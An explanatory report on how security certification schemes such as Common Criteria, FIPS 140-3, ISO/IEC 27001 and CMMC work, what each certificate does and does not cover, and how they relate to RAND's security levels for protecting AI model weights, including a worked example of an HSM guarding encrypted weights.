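# Certifying products or certifying organizations: security assurance schemes and the protection of AI model weights

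## What does a security certificate certify, and why ask it of AI developers?

Security certification gives buyers and regulators assurance about things they cannot easily inspect themselves. An independent body checks a product, service or organization against published security requirements and issues a certificate if it passes. Governments have long required such certificates for encryption equipment, and many companies routinely ask their suppliers for them. More recently, the question of certification has come up for the companies that train the most capable AI models. Each of them holds files that would be worth a great deal to a thief, and outsiders have little evidence that the files are safe beyond the company's word.

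Some security certificates cover a product, and others cover an organization. A laboratory can attack a lock with picks and drills for a set number of minutes and certify that the model holds out. That certificate does not cover how a buyer uses the lock, such as whether he screws it into a rotten door frame or keeps the key under the mat. An auditor can instead certify a locksmith by checking how the business vets its staff, who may cut duplicate keys and where it keeps customers' addresses. Passing shows that the locksmith runs an orderly business, but the audit does not test the locks the business sells.

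### Schemes, assessors, units and scopes

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a list of definitions from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. A *scheme* is a set of rules that sets out what to assess, the requirements and the method of assessment. In practice, it also settles who may assess and who issues the certificate. The *unit of certification* is the thing the certificate covers. ISO/IEC calls it the "object of conformity assessment", and it can be almost anything, including a product, process, service, installation, person, organization, or a combination of these.

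A certificate's *scope* is the set of assets, people, places and processes that the assessor examines, and two certificates with the same unit can differ widely in scope. A firm with three offices may put only one in scope and still display the certificate at all three. *Information Security Certifications* (Casper and Esterle, 2007), a primer for the European Union's network security agency, tells readers to ask whether a certificate covers the company or just a department, the product or just a component. It also warns that people who rely on a certificate may take it to be comprehensive when the scheme let the holder apply it narrowly.

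An applicant requests a certificate, an *assessor* (also called an evaluator or auditor) examines the unit and writes a report, and a certification body uses that report to decide whether to issue the certificate. An accreditation body, often with a government mandate, checks that the assessors and certifiers are competent. Casper and Esterle explain that different organizations often do the examining and the issuing because a body that wants its certificate to be widely adopted has a reason to make it easy to get. ISO/IEC reserves the word "certification" for a statement by a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. It calls a company's statement of its own conformity a "declaration".

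### Four schemes

Two of the best-known security schemes certify products, and two certify organizations.

Under **Common Criteria**, national authorities such as Germany's BSI certify IT products after a laboratory has evaluated them against the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. Vendors need the certificate mainly to sell to governments and other buyers that require it. The certificate covers the Target of Evaluation (TOE), which is the product, or the part of a product, that the laboratory examined.

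**FIPS 140-3** is a standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware, software or firmware within a defined boundary that encrypts data and protects the keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it and, with Canada's cyber security agency, validates modules against it. US federal agencies must use validated modules to encrypt sensitive unclassified data, so vendors who want their business need the validation.

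ISO and IEC also publish **ISO/IEC 27001**, but private certification companies do the audits and issue the certificates, mostly to firms whose customers ask for one. The certificate covers an information security management system (ISMS), the set of policies, risk assessments and controls that an organization, or the part of it in scope, uses to protect its information.

**CMMC.** The US Department of War, until recently the Department of Defense, runs the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Its contractors and subcontractors must reach a given level to win contracts that involve sensitive government information. At Level 2, which protects controlled unclassified information (CUI), they must meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171.

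On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended the second phase of CMMC, which would have brought in third-party assessments from November. According to the department's *About CMMC*, the scheme may for now require only self-assessments, although the department keeps the option of selected government-led ones. In the vocabulary above, most of what CMMC currently produces is therefore declaration, despite its name. The pause may not last in this form. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the scheme's problems.

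Under all four schemes, a certificate establishes conformity with the requirements, within the scope, at the time of the assessment, though people tend to read it as proof of security. Casper and Esterle made this point in 2007, adding that third-party evaluation mostly consisted of checking documents and rarely tested whether the implementation worked. Their primer is old and mainly collects the opinions of certification experts, so it is weak evidence of how often that happened. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports similar criticism from September 2026, when the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, summed up the feedback on CMMC with the words "Compliance doesn't equal security." She also described compliance as a check at one point in time. To keep a certificate valid, schemes repeat the assessment, which ISO/IEC terms surveillance, and the issuer can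 suspend or withdraw the certificate when the holder no longer meets the requirements.

### What there is to steal

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers, called *model weights*, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. RAND (2024), a US research organization, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* why a thief would want the weights more than anything else a developer owns. To reproduce them from scratch, a rival needs the training data, the algorithmic improvements and an enormous amount of computing. RAND, citing Stanford University's AI Index report for 2024, gave the training cost of GPT-4 as $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra as nearly $200 million. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure into which the numbers fit, and enough computing power to run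 the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Someone who steals a model's weights can get around the developer's safeguards. A developer that serves its model over the internet can monitor what customers ask, block dangerous requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy that runs on someone else's machines. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can train the model further. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, pointed out that a thief can remove this safety training too. The developer also cannot take the copy back. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked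 irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

None of this concerns models whose developers publish the weights, since there is no point in guarding one copy of a public file. Developers that keep their weights private can guard them more easily than some of their other secrets, because a leading model's weights file runs to terabytes and can stay on a limited number of servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) contrasts the file with the techniques behind the model, which researchers know by heart and can give away in a short conversation.

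### Five levels of protection, five classes of attacker

How well a developer should protect its weights depends on who is trying to take them. Most discussions of the subject now use the scale in RAND's report. The report sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the class of attacker that a system at that level should withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who have since built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, call RAND's original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level".

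| Level | Attacker class | Comparable effort | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, with some infrastructure of their own | Individual professional hackers |
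| SL3 | OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far smaller means but real access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
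| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

From OC3 to OC5, the attackers' headcount grows a hundredfold and their budget a thousandfold. The definitions also become weaker at the highest level. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system is one that someone could plausibly claim thwarts most of its attackers' operations.

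RAND's benchmark for each level is the set of measures it estimates to be the minimum. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off local devices. At SL3, even authorized staff work with them only through software that makes copying hard, and the company runs a program against insider threats. SL4 adds hardware that caps how fast data can leave the system, and SL5 puts the stored weights on a completely isolated network. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

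These benchmarks rest on expert judgment. RAND interviewed about thirty specialists, many of them from AI companies and the US government, and had them rate on a five-point scale how feasible each of 38 ways of stealing weights would be for each class of attacker. It then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level at which the attack it addresses became a realistic worry. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lower levels are therefore a fairly reliable description of good practice, but whether a developer has reached SL4 depends heavily on which specialists one believes.

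No one certifies companies at SL3 or SL4, though people sometimes talk as if a company could be awarded a level. RAND states that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attach the same warning to theirs. RAND's levels have some elements of a certification scheme, namely something to assess and a list of measures, but they lack an assessment method, approved assessors and anyone to issue a certificate. They also differ from a scheme in requiring a forecast. An assessor can establish that a company encrypts its weights, but can only predict whether the company would defeat a hundred professionals with a year to work. RAND does include requirements from existing schemes among its much longer lists of measures. SL3 includes the NIST requirements that underlie CMMC Level 2, with CMMC Level 3 to follow, and SL4 includes the strictest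 tier of FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services.

### The case for an outside check

Without a certification scheme, the public has to guess how secure AI developers are. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group preparing for SL5, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. She said this was her own impression from dealing with the companies and that none of it was publicly stated. The estimate is also more than a year old.

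For most firms, security would be their own affair, since a company that loses its trade secrets bears most of the loss. RAND argues for treating AI developers differently because a stolen model could harm people who never dealt with the developer, and might even affect national security. Several developers have published policies that promise stronger security as their models become more capable. Such a promise is useful to a government only if both sides agree on what a given set of measures will stop. With an outside check, the government would also know whether the measures are in place.

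If outsiders are to do that checking, they need a unit to certify and a scope. They could certify equipment with a boundary that a laboratory can attack, such as the chips that process the weights and the devices that store the encryption keys. They could certify the company, including its hiring, access rules and response to incidents. Or they could start from the weights and trace every server, laptop, employee and outside supplier that stores, handles or secures a copy, which gives a *scope by data flow*. RAND notes that a developer whose security is otherwise comprehensive can still lose its weights through one additional, less secure copy. The unit and scope that the scheme prescribes determine whether an assessor would look for that copy.

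## How do Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3 certify a product?

Under both schemes, an independent laboratory evaluates the product and the result is published under a government's name. In Common Criteria, the vendor largely chooses the security claims that the laboratory checks, whereas FIPS 140-3 applies the same list of requirements to every cryptographic module, and the vendor chooses only how strict a version to meet.

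### A Common Criteria evaluation, step by step

The vendor first chooses the Target of Evaluation, which is often only part of the product, in particular configurations. A firewall maker can leave out the remote-support feature and tell buyers to switch it off, and the certificate then covers the firewall only with that feature off.

Next, the vendor writes the *Security Target*, which describes the threats the product should counter, the environment in which it will run and the requirements the vendor claims it meets. The laboratory evaluates the product only against this document, so anyone who wants to know what a certificate means has to read it. Vendors usually publish it.

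The vendor picks most of the requirements from a standard catalogue. *Security functional requirements* describe what the product does. They fall into eleven classes, such as cryptography, user authentication and audit. One audit requirement is that the product can link each logged event to the user who caused it. *Security assurance requirements* specify what the vendor must hand over and what the evaluator must do, such as review the design, repeat some of the vendor's tests or try to break into the product.

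Two database companies could write very different Security Targets, leaving buyers no common basis for comparing their products. Groups of buyers, often governments, therefore write *Protection Profiles*, each a shared set of requirements for one type of product. The United States accepts only evaluations against an approved profile, but for a long time most vendors elsewhere did not use one. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, in *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, analyzed the Security Targets of 1,876 products with valid certificates and found that on average 14 percent conformed to a profile. Even databases and operating systems that did conform varied considerably in the number of functional requirements they covered. The sample dates from the Windows 7 era, and the participating countries have since agreed to favor profiles, so the share is probably higher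 now.

The assurance requirements come in seven standard packages, the *Evaluation Assurance Levels* EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the evaluator checked the vendor's claims more thoroughly, so a product with a few modest functions can hold a higher level than one with many ambitious ones. The most common grade in Kaluvuri and colleagues' sample was EAL4+, where the plus marks assurance requirements beyond the package.

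In the *vulnerability analysis*, the part of the evaluation most like a real attack, the evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses and the vendor's documents for others, then tries to exploit them. The evaluator tries harder at higher levels. Up to EAL3 the product must resist an attacker with "basic" attack potential, and at EAL6 and EAL7 one with "high" potential. Evaluators calculate the potential an attack needs by adding points for time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. RAND's classes OC1 to OC5 also grade attackers by their resources, but those attackers can recruit an insider or go through a supplier, while the evaluator attacks only the Target of Evaluation, in the configuration and environment that the Security Target describes.

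The vendor pays the laboratory, but the certification body checks the laboratory's work and publishes a report with the certificate. Other countries in the Common Criteria arrangement generally recognize the certificate only up to EAL2 or where the product met a profile that the countries wrote together. European authorities recognize higher levels among themselves. According to Kaluvuri and colleagues, an evaluation at EAL4 can take one to two years, and by the end the vendor has often released a newer version of the product.

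### What the assumptions leave outside the certificate

Security Targets usually include assumptions about the *operational environment*, meaning everything around the product. Typical assumptions are that administrators are trained, follow the manual and mean no harm, and that the equipment is in guarded premises. Each assumption removes a group of attacks from the evaluation. Assuming a locked server room excludes attacks that require opening the case. Assuming honest administrators means that a database will not fail the evaluation because its administrator can copy everything in it.

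A certification can also rely on assumptions about other machines. Microsoft had versions of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 certified against a profile that assumed every system they communicated with was under the same management and security policy. Ordinary internet use violates that assumption.

The evaluator examines the assumptions only on paper. He checks that either the product or a stated requirement on its operating environment deals with every threat, reads the manuals that explain those requirements to the buyer, and follows the installation instructions. After the sale, the buyer is responsible for meeting the requirements, and nobody from the scheme visits to check. It is hard to see how this could work otherwise, since a laboratory cannot inspect the server rooms of thousands of customers, and almost no product is secure against its own administrators. Still, the assumption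 of honest administrators is a problem for an AI developer, because RAND's SL3 covers insiders with real access, and a certificate based on that assumption is no evidence of protection against them.

### How FIPS 140-3 validates a module

The US and Canadian governments set up their joint validation program in 1995. Before that, each government office had to assess encryption products for itself. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), the vendor hires an accredited laboratory, and the two governments review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. The technical requirements come from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. For each requirement, a companion standard lists what must be true of the module, what evidence the vendor must supply and what steps the tester must take.

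The vendor first defines the module's *boundary*, which can enclose a chip, a circuit board, a whole appliance or a software library. The laboratory examines what lies inside it. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an engineering blog post, lists what lies outside: the application that calls the module, the access control around it, the key management rules, the people who hold the operator cards and the procedure they used to load the first keys.

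For each module, the program publishes a *Security Policy*, in which the vendor describes the module's functions and tested configurations and tells operators how to run it. It is not a set of company rules for staff. Like a Security Target, it is the document to read before relying on the certificate, but the vendor cannot use it to choose the requirements.

NIST sets four "increasing, qualitative levels of security" across eleven areas, including authentication, physical security, self-tests and key management. The levels work roughly as follows.

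- Level 1 requires approved algorithms that work correctly, with almost no physical protection. A software library can reach it.
- Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering, and operators must log in under a role.
- Level 3 requires each operator to log in as an individual, and the module must erase its keys when someone opens its cover.
- Level 4 is for hostile surroundings. The module must detect attempts to penetrate it from any direction and protect itself against abnormal voltage and temperature.

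The laboratory grades each area separately, and the lowest grade becomes the overall level.

FIPS 140-3 testing is conformance testing, in which the tester checks a module against a list of requirements. It has no equivalent of the open-ended search for vulnerabilities in a Common Criteria evaluation. This makes results easier to compare, because two Level 3 modules have met the same requirements, but attacks missing from the list go untested. One of the eleven areas, "non-invasive security", concerns attacks that recover keys by measuring things like a device's power consumption. NIST has not yet set any requirements for it, so the manual marks it "not applicable" by default. Vendors that have built in such protection may claim it under another heading.

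Even inside the boundary, the certificate covers a module only when it operates in the *approved mode*. Many modules also offer algorithms that NIST has not approved, because some customers need them. It is unclear how many customers use the approved mode. 808bits repeats a claim by an unnamed sales engineer at a manufacturer that over 90 percent of the customers who buy FIPS-enabled hardware switch FIPS mode off. This is hearsay about one vendor, but it suggests that buyers should ask whether the mode is on.

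The certificate also lists the *tested operating environments*, the combinations of operating system and hardware on which the laboratory tested the module. A vendor or user may run Level 1 software on other compatible systems and affirm that it still complies. The program then makes no statement about whether the module works correctly there or about the strength of the keys it generates.

The Go Cryptographic Module, a software library for programs written in Go, illustrates these limits. NIST's up-to-date register, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), lists the module's Level 1 certificate as active until November 2031. Physical security does not apply to the module. Under the certificate's caveat, the validation covers only the approved mode and gives no assurance about the strength of keys that come from outside the module.

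### When the product changes

Both kinds of certificate apply to a particular version of a product, but vendors update their products often. Under Common Criteria, the certificate does not cover a new version if the changes affect the Target of Evaluation. Through a process called *assurance continuity*, the vendor sends the certification body an analysis of the changes and their effects. If the changes are minor, the body adds the new version to the certificate through a maintenance report. If they are major, a laboratory evaluates the product again, though it can reuse much of the earlier work.

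Maintenance is optional for the vendor and costs money. Kaluvuri and colleagues found only about a fifth of certified products under maintenance, and about 15 percent when they left out chips and smart cards. They asked whether a vendor that finds a flaw should fix it and technically lose the certificate, or keep selling the vulnerable version to stay certified.

Users of FIPS modules face the same dilemma. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016), last revised in August 2026, confirms that the original version stays validated and the patched one is not. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) NIST nevertheless strongly recommends patching first and revalidating afterwards. This advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with the program's own manual, which treats unvalidated encryption as no protection and the data as plaintext. Read literally,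 the manual implies that when an agency patches its encryption module, its data counts as unencrypted until the patched version is validated.

The manual lists twelve routes by which a module can enter the program or update its entry. Four of them cover most changes to the code:

| Change | What the laboratory does | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on security | Confirms this and tests the affected points | Adds the new version; same expiry date |
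| Fix for a published vulnerability | Tests the fix and runs a shortened set of regression tests | Adds the fixed version; same expiry date; the old version normally comes off |
| Less than 30% of security-relevant items | Runs the full regression tests and applies all current rules | New certificate, normally valid for five years |
| Anything larger | Tests the module as if it were new | New certificate, normally valid for five years |

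The 30 percent limit applies separately to algorithms, keys and similar secrets, security services, self-tests and the module's security states. A vendor that changes two of ten services, or 20 percent, stays under the limit. Users cannot use these routes, because any modification they make invalidates the validation.

Revalidation can take a long time even for widely used software. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) follows the case of OpenSSL, an encryption library. Version 3.5, released in April 2025, added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The matching module received its certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later, and companies that build the library into their products still had to package and test it. Urgent patches can take the faster route, but this update was a major new feature.

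A certificate can also lose its standing when the product has not changed. FIPS 140-2 dates from 2001, and modules validated under it remained on sale for years after FIPS 140-3 replaced it. NIST announced that agencies could use these modules in new systems until September 21, 2026, after which it would move the certificates to its Historical list. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), published that day, treated the change as going ahead on schedule. An agency may keep using a historical module if it has judged the risk for itself, but a revoked certificate no longer counts as evidence of compliance. NIST revokes certificates for reasons such as a serious flaw or false information in the application.

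A FIPS 140-2 module was thus no easier to attack on September 22 than on September 20, but a company that wants to sell it for new federal systems needs a FIPS 140-3 certificate. These are still fairly scarce, with 854 entries in Hurst's collection of public validation records by December.

### How far the evaluators look into the vendor

Product evaluation also examines, to a limited extent, the company that makes the product. Common Criteria has a class of assurance requirements for the product's life cycle, which cover how the vendor tracks versions of the code, prevents anyone from swapping the product during delivery, and handles reports of flaws. From EAL3 upwards, the vendor must also describe how it protects its development sites, including physical security, procedures and staff vetting. The evaluator must confirm that the vendor applies these measures, often by visiting the site,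 and may check who can enter the building, who can change the source code and what happens to faulty samples.

Chip makers go through such audits often because many products come out of the same design offices and factories. Germany's BSI certifies sites separately so that one audit can serve several evaluations. A site certificate comes closer to certifying an organization than anything else in Common Criteria. But the auditor checks only whether someone could steal the product's design or tamper with the product before it reaches the customer, and has no reason to look at the payroll system or at customer data in another building.

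FIPS 140-3 also includes life-cycle assurance among its eleven areas, with requirements for version control, design, testing, delivery and guidance. Laboratories check these mainly from the vendor's documents. After validation, the vendor must keep monitoring the public vulnerability database and deal with any entry that affects the module's security. If it does not, the program can revoke the certificate.

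These requirements all concern the company that makes the product. Neither scheme examines the company that buys it.

### A worked example: the key to encrypted weights

A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates encryption keys, stores them and uses them on request. ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* reports that Thales Trusted Cyber Technologies recently obtained certificate number 5450, at Level 3, for its Luna T7 cryptographic module. The company builds this module into a plug-in card, a network appliance, a hosted service and a key-management product. The certificate covers only the module, so a customer who buys the network appliance gets a validated module inside a larger product.

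Suppose an AI developer uses such a device to protect its weights. The weights are too large for the HSM to encrypt directly, so a server encrypts them with a *data key*. The HSM then encrypts the data key with a *master key* that it keeps inside. The developer stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted weights, and a thief who copies the disks can read neither.

To run the model, the developer has to reverse the process. A server logs in to the HSM and sends the encrypted data key. The HSM checks the login, decrypts the data key and returns it over a protected connection. The server uses the key to decrypt the weights, then loads them into the memory of the AI chips. The table compares what a Level 3 certificate covers at each point with what it leaves to the developer.

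| Event | Covered by the certificate | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff create the master key | The device generates it by an approved method, in the approved mode | Who took part, who holds the backups, and the strength of any key brought in from elsewhere |
| A server asks for the data key | The device identifies the caller before it acts | Who may have a login, how well they guard it, and whether this request makes sense |
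| The device decrypts the data key | The algorithm works correctly, and the master key does not leave in readable form | What the server does with the data key |
| The server decrypts the weights | Nothing | Every readable copy, in memory, on disk, in a backup or on a researcher's machine |
| A thief carries off the device | Opening the cover erases the keys | Guards and locks, and whether the thief also has a valid login |
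| The manufacturer releases a firmware update | The old version only, until the laboratory has tested the new one | Whether to install the update in the meantime |

A Common Criteria certificate for the same device could add a vulnerability analysis in which evaluators tried to extract the master key, perhaps using the power measurements that FIPS 140-3 leaves out. It would not change the right-hand column much, because the Security Target would probably assume a guarded room, careful administrators and client software that protects its own login credentials.

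The certificate's usefulness to the developer therefore depends on the type of attack. It is good evidence that the weights are safe from someone who steals the disks or the HSM itself, provided the disks hold no unencrypted copy. It does not help against someone who has taken over the server that loads the model, because that server has a valid login and the HSM is supposed to respond to it. The attacker does not need the master key, and can instead request the data key as the server does every day or copy the weights once they are in memory. A Level 4 HSM would be harder to drill into, freeze or disrupt with a voltage spike, but it would still release the data key to the same login.

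## How do ISO/IEC 27001 and CMMC certify an organization, and how much of it?

A hardware security module releases keys to anyone with a valid login, so the safety of the data depends on how the organization issues logins, monitors their use and cancels them when people leave. ISO/IEC 27001 and CMMC both cover these practices. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company identifies its own risks and chooses its protections, and an auditor checks that it does this properly. Under CMMC, the government sets the same requirements for every contractor at a given level, and the assessment covers every place in the company where one kind of data goes.

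### How a company manages its risks under ISO/IEC 27001

The current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 dates from 2022. Its main clauses set requirements for an information security management system (ISMS), a routine for managers that need not involve special software. Top managers adopt a security policy and make named people responsible for it. The company then assesses its risks, deals with them, measures the results, audits itself and corrects what it finds wrong. It cannot skip any of these steps, but it has a lot of freedom in how it carries them out.

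In the risk assessment, the company first decides how to rate risks and how much risk to accept. It then identifies what could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information in scope, and gives each risk an owner, usually a manager, who answers for it. Suppose a payroll company scores likelihood and harm from 1 to 5, multiplies the two and accepts anything up to 8. It rates the theft of salary records through a stolen password 4 on both, for a score of 16. It could drop the service, shift some of the loss to an insurer or add protections. It issues hardware login tokens, which lower the likelihood to 2 and the score to 8, and the risk's owner signs off on the remaining risk.

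The standard contains no scoring formula and no ceiling on acceptable risk. A less cautious company could accept any risk scoring up to 16 and leave its passwords as they are, provided it applied its method consistently and the owner signed. The company has to take laws and customer contracts into account, which limits this freedom somewhat. An auditor can also challenge a rating that does not fit the facts, but cannot impose a lower ceiling. The standard also does not specify which attackers the company must withstand. RAND's SL3 is defined by the ability to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, while a company could earn an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate with a risk assessment that treats both as unlikely threats.

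The company compares the protections it has chosen with a reference list in the standard's Annex A to catch oversights. The list has 93 controls: 37 organizational, 8 about people, 14 physical and 34 technological. Most are a sentence or two long. The one on cryptography requires rules for the effective use of encryption, including key management, but does not prescribe an algorithm or a device. A company might satisfy it with either a FIPS-validated security module or an ordinary software key store.

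The company records its choices in a *Statement of Applicability*, which lists the controls it considers necessary, why it needs them and whether it has put them in place. The document also justifies leaving out any of the 93. A firm that writes no software can leave out secure coding, for example. The Statement of Applicability is to an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate roughly what the Security Target is to a Common Criteria certificate, and the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate cites its version. But companies often keep the statement confidential or show it only to customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement, so most outsiders see the certificate without the list of controls.

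### What the auditor checks

A certification company audits the ISMS in two stages. In stage 1, the auditor mainly reads documents, including the scope, the risk assessment, the Statement of Applicability and the records of the organization's internal audit, and decides whether the organization is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, often some weeks later, the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and looks at records to find out whether staff do what the documents describe.

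Auditors cannot check everything, so they take samples. To test how the company withdraws access rights, an auditor might pick fifteen people who left in the past year and compare each person's last day with the date the IT department closed their account. If two accounts stayed open for a month, the company has to explain why and fix the cause. The auditor will not see accounts that stayed open if they belonged to people outside the sample.

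Auditors also sample sites when a company has many similar ones. The general rules for management-system audits take the square root of the number of sites as a starting point, so an auditor might visit five of 25 branches plus the head office. Audit time depends mainly on how many people are in scope. A first audit usually starts at about twelve auditor-days for a hundred people, and the certification company adjusts that figure for complexity.

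A *major nonconformity*, meaning a failure that casts doubt on whether the management system works, blocks the certificate until the company corrects it. For minor lapses, the auditor accepts a plan to correct them. The certificate lasts three years. The auditor returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and the company goes through a full recertification audit before the certificate expires.

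The standard does not require a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, and the certification auditor does not perform one in any of these audits. One control requires the company to find out about technical vulnerabilities in its systems, judge its exposure and act on them, but a scanner and a patching schedule may be enough for that. If the company has commissioned a penetration test, the auditor can read the report and check that someone dealt with the findings. The certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that a company notices and corrects its mistakes, but much weaker evidence about whether it could keep out a skilled intruder.

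### How CMMC checks contractors

For years, a contract clause has required US defense contractors that handle CUI to meet NIST SP 800-171, but for most of that time the Pentagon largely accepted their own statements that they complied. CMMC adds a formal assessment. Its design also matters outside the defense industry, because Congress has told the Pentagon to draw on frameworks such as CMMC when it writes security requirements for AI suppliers.

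Under the full CMMC scheme, accredited private companies known as C3PAOs do the outside assessments for Level 2, and a Pentagon body called DIBCAC does them for Level 3, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*.

| Level | Information it protects | Requirements | Assessor in the full scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, meaning non-public information from ordinary contract work | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor itself, every year |
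| 2 | CUI | 110, from NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor or a C3PAO, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | CUI that the most capable attackers are likely to target | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | DIBCAC, every three years |

Since the July suspension, officials must also remove outside assessment requirements from existing contracts, under the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reports that a September 3 memo made the suspension binding on contracting officers. The suspension was still in force at the time of a congressional hearing on November 18, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

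The requirements have not changed. According to the Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024), a self-assessment and a C3PAO assessment apply the same 110 requirements, though only the C3PAO assessment can lead to a certification. The requirements fall into fourteen families, such as access control, incident response, personnel security and physical protection. Among other things, the contractor must screen people before they get access to CUI, escort visitors, scan for vulnerabilities and use FIPS-validated cryptography to protect the confidentiality of CUI. A companion document breaks the 110 requirements down into 320 points to check, and for each one the assessor can examine documents, interview staff or test a mechanism. Testing means trying a control to see whether it works, for example by trying to log in without the second factor, and does not include trying to break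 in.

Level 3 comes closer to dealing with a determined attacker. Its 24 extra requirements include a 24-hour security operations center, active searches for intruders who have already got in, and a penetration test at least once a year. The contractor arranges the test, and DIBCAC checks that it did so.

### Scores and signatures

A Level 2 assessment starts from 110 points and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement the contractor fails, depending on how much harm the gap could do. A contractor that met none of the requirements would score minus 203. A contractor with at least 88 points can receive a conditional status and has 180 days to close the remaining gaps. It may leave only certain gaps open, mostly in requirements worth one point.

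Suppose a contractor loses 3 points for encrypting its CUI with an unvalidated module. It loses another 3 because it requires multi-factor login for administrators and remote users but not for ordinary staff in the office, and 4 more for failing four one-point requirements. Its score is 100, well above the threshold, but it still fails until it fixes the login gap. It can fix the encryption gap later because the rules make an exception for encryption that works but lacks validation.

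CMMC also eases the patching dilemma that FIPS 140-3 creates. If a contractor patches a validated module and the new version has no certificate yet, the contractor can record a "temporary deficiency" and a plan to address it, and an assessor can still count the requirement as met.

Certification at Level 2 or 3 lasts three years, and a senior company official must affirm every year that the company still complies. A contractor that knowingly misleads the government in this affirmation to get paid can be sued under the False Claims Act. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a recent case that rested on older contract clauses. The Justice Department alleged that two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, had gone for long periods without the required system security plans and had submitted inaccurate assessments.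 It did not allege any particular breach. The companies settled, so no court tested the allegations, but the case suggests that the threat of a lawsuit can partly substitute for an outside assessor when companies assess themselves.

### Who draws the line around the scope

Under ISO/IEC 27001, the organization sets its own scope. It must consider its circumstances, what customers and regulators expect of it, and where its work depends on others, and then write the scope down. The certificate includes a short version, which for an invented payroll company might read "Development, operation and support of the PayWell platform from the Leeds office, in accordance with Statement of Applicability version 3.2."

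A customer can tell from this statement that the company's other products and offices are outside the scope. It is harder to tell whether the engineers' laptops, the corporate email system or the IT department that runs both are inside it. The certification company has to check that the risk assessment covers such points of contact, so the platform team cannot ignore its dependence on an IT department outside the scope. But the team might handle that dependence with an internal service agreement, and the auditor would then examine the agreement and how the team monitors it, without auditing the IT department as a whole.

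CMMC bases the scope of an assessment on where CUI goes. The contractor traces that flow and sorts its equipment, people and facilities into five categories. The assessor treats each category differently, as the examples from an engineering firm show.

| Category | What belongs in it | Example | What a Level 2 assessor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUI Assets | Anything that processes, stores or transmits CUI | The server that holds the drawings | Assesses it against all 110 requirements |
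| Security Protection Assets | Anything that provides security for the scope | The firewall, the log-monitoring service, the network administrators | Assesses the requirements relevant to the protection it provides |
| Contractor Risk Managed Assets | Systems that could handle CUI but, under company policy, are not meant to | Sales laptops on the same network | Reads the security plan, and makes a limited check if something looks doubtful |
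| Specialized Assets | Equipment that can handle CUI but that nobody can fully secure | A milling machine that reads the drawings | Reads the security plan |
| Out-of-Scope Assets | Systems that cannot handle CUI, are separated from it and do not protect it | Payroll on a separate network | Nothing |

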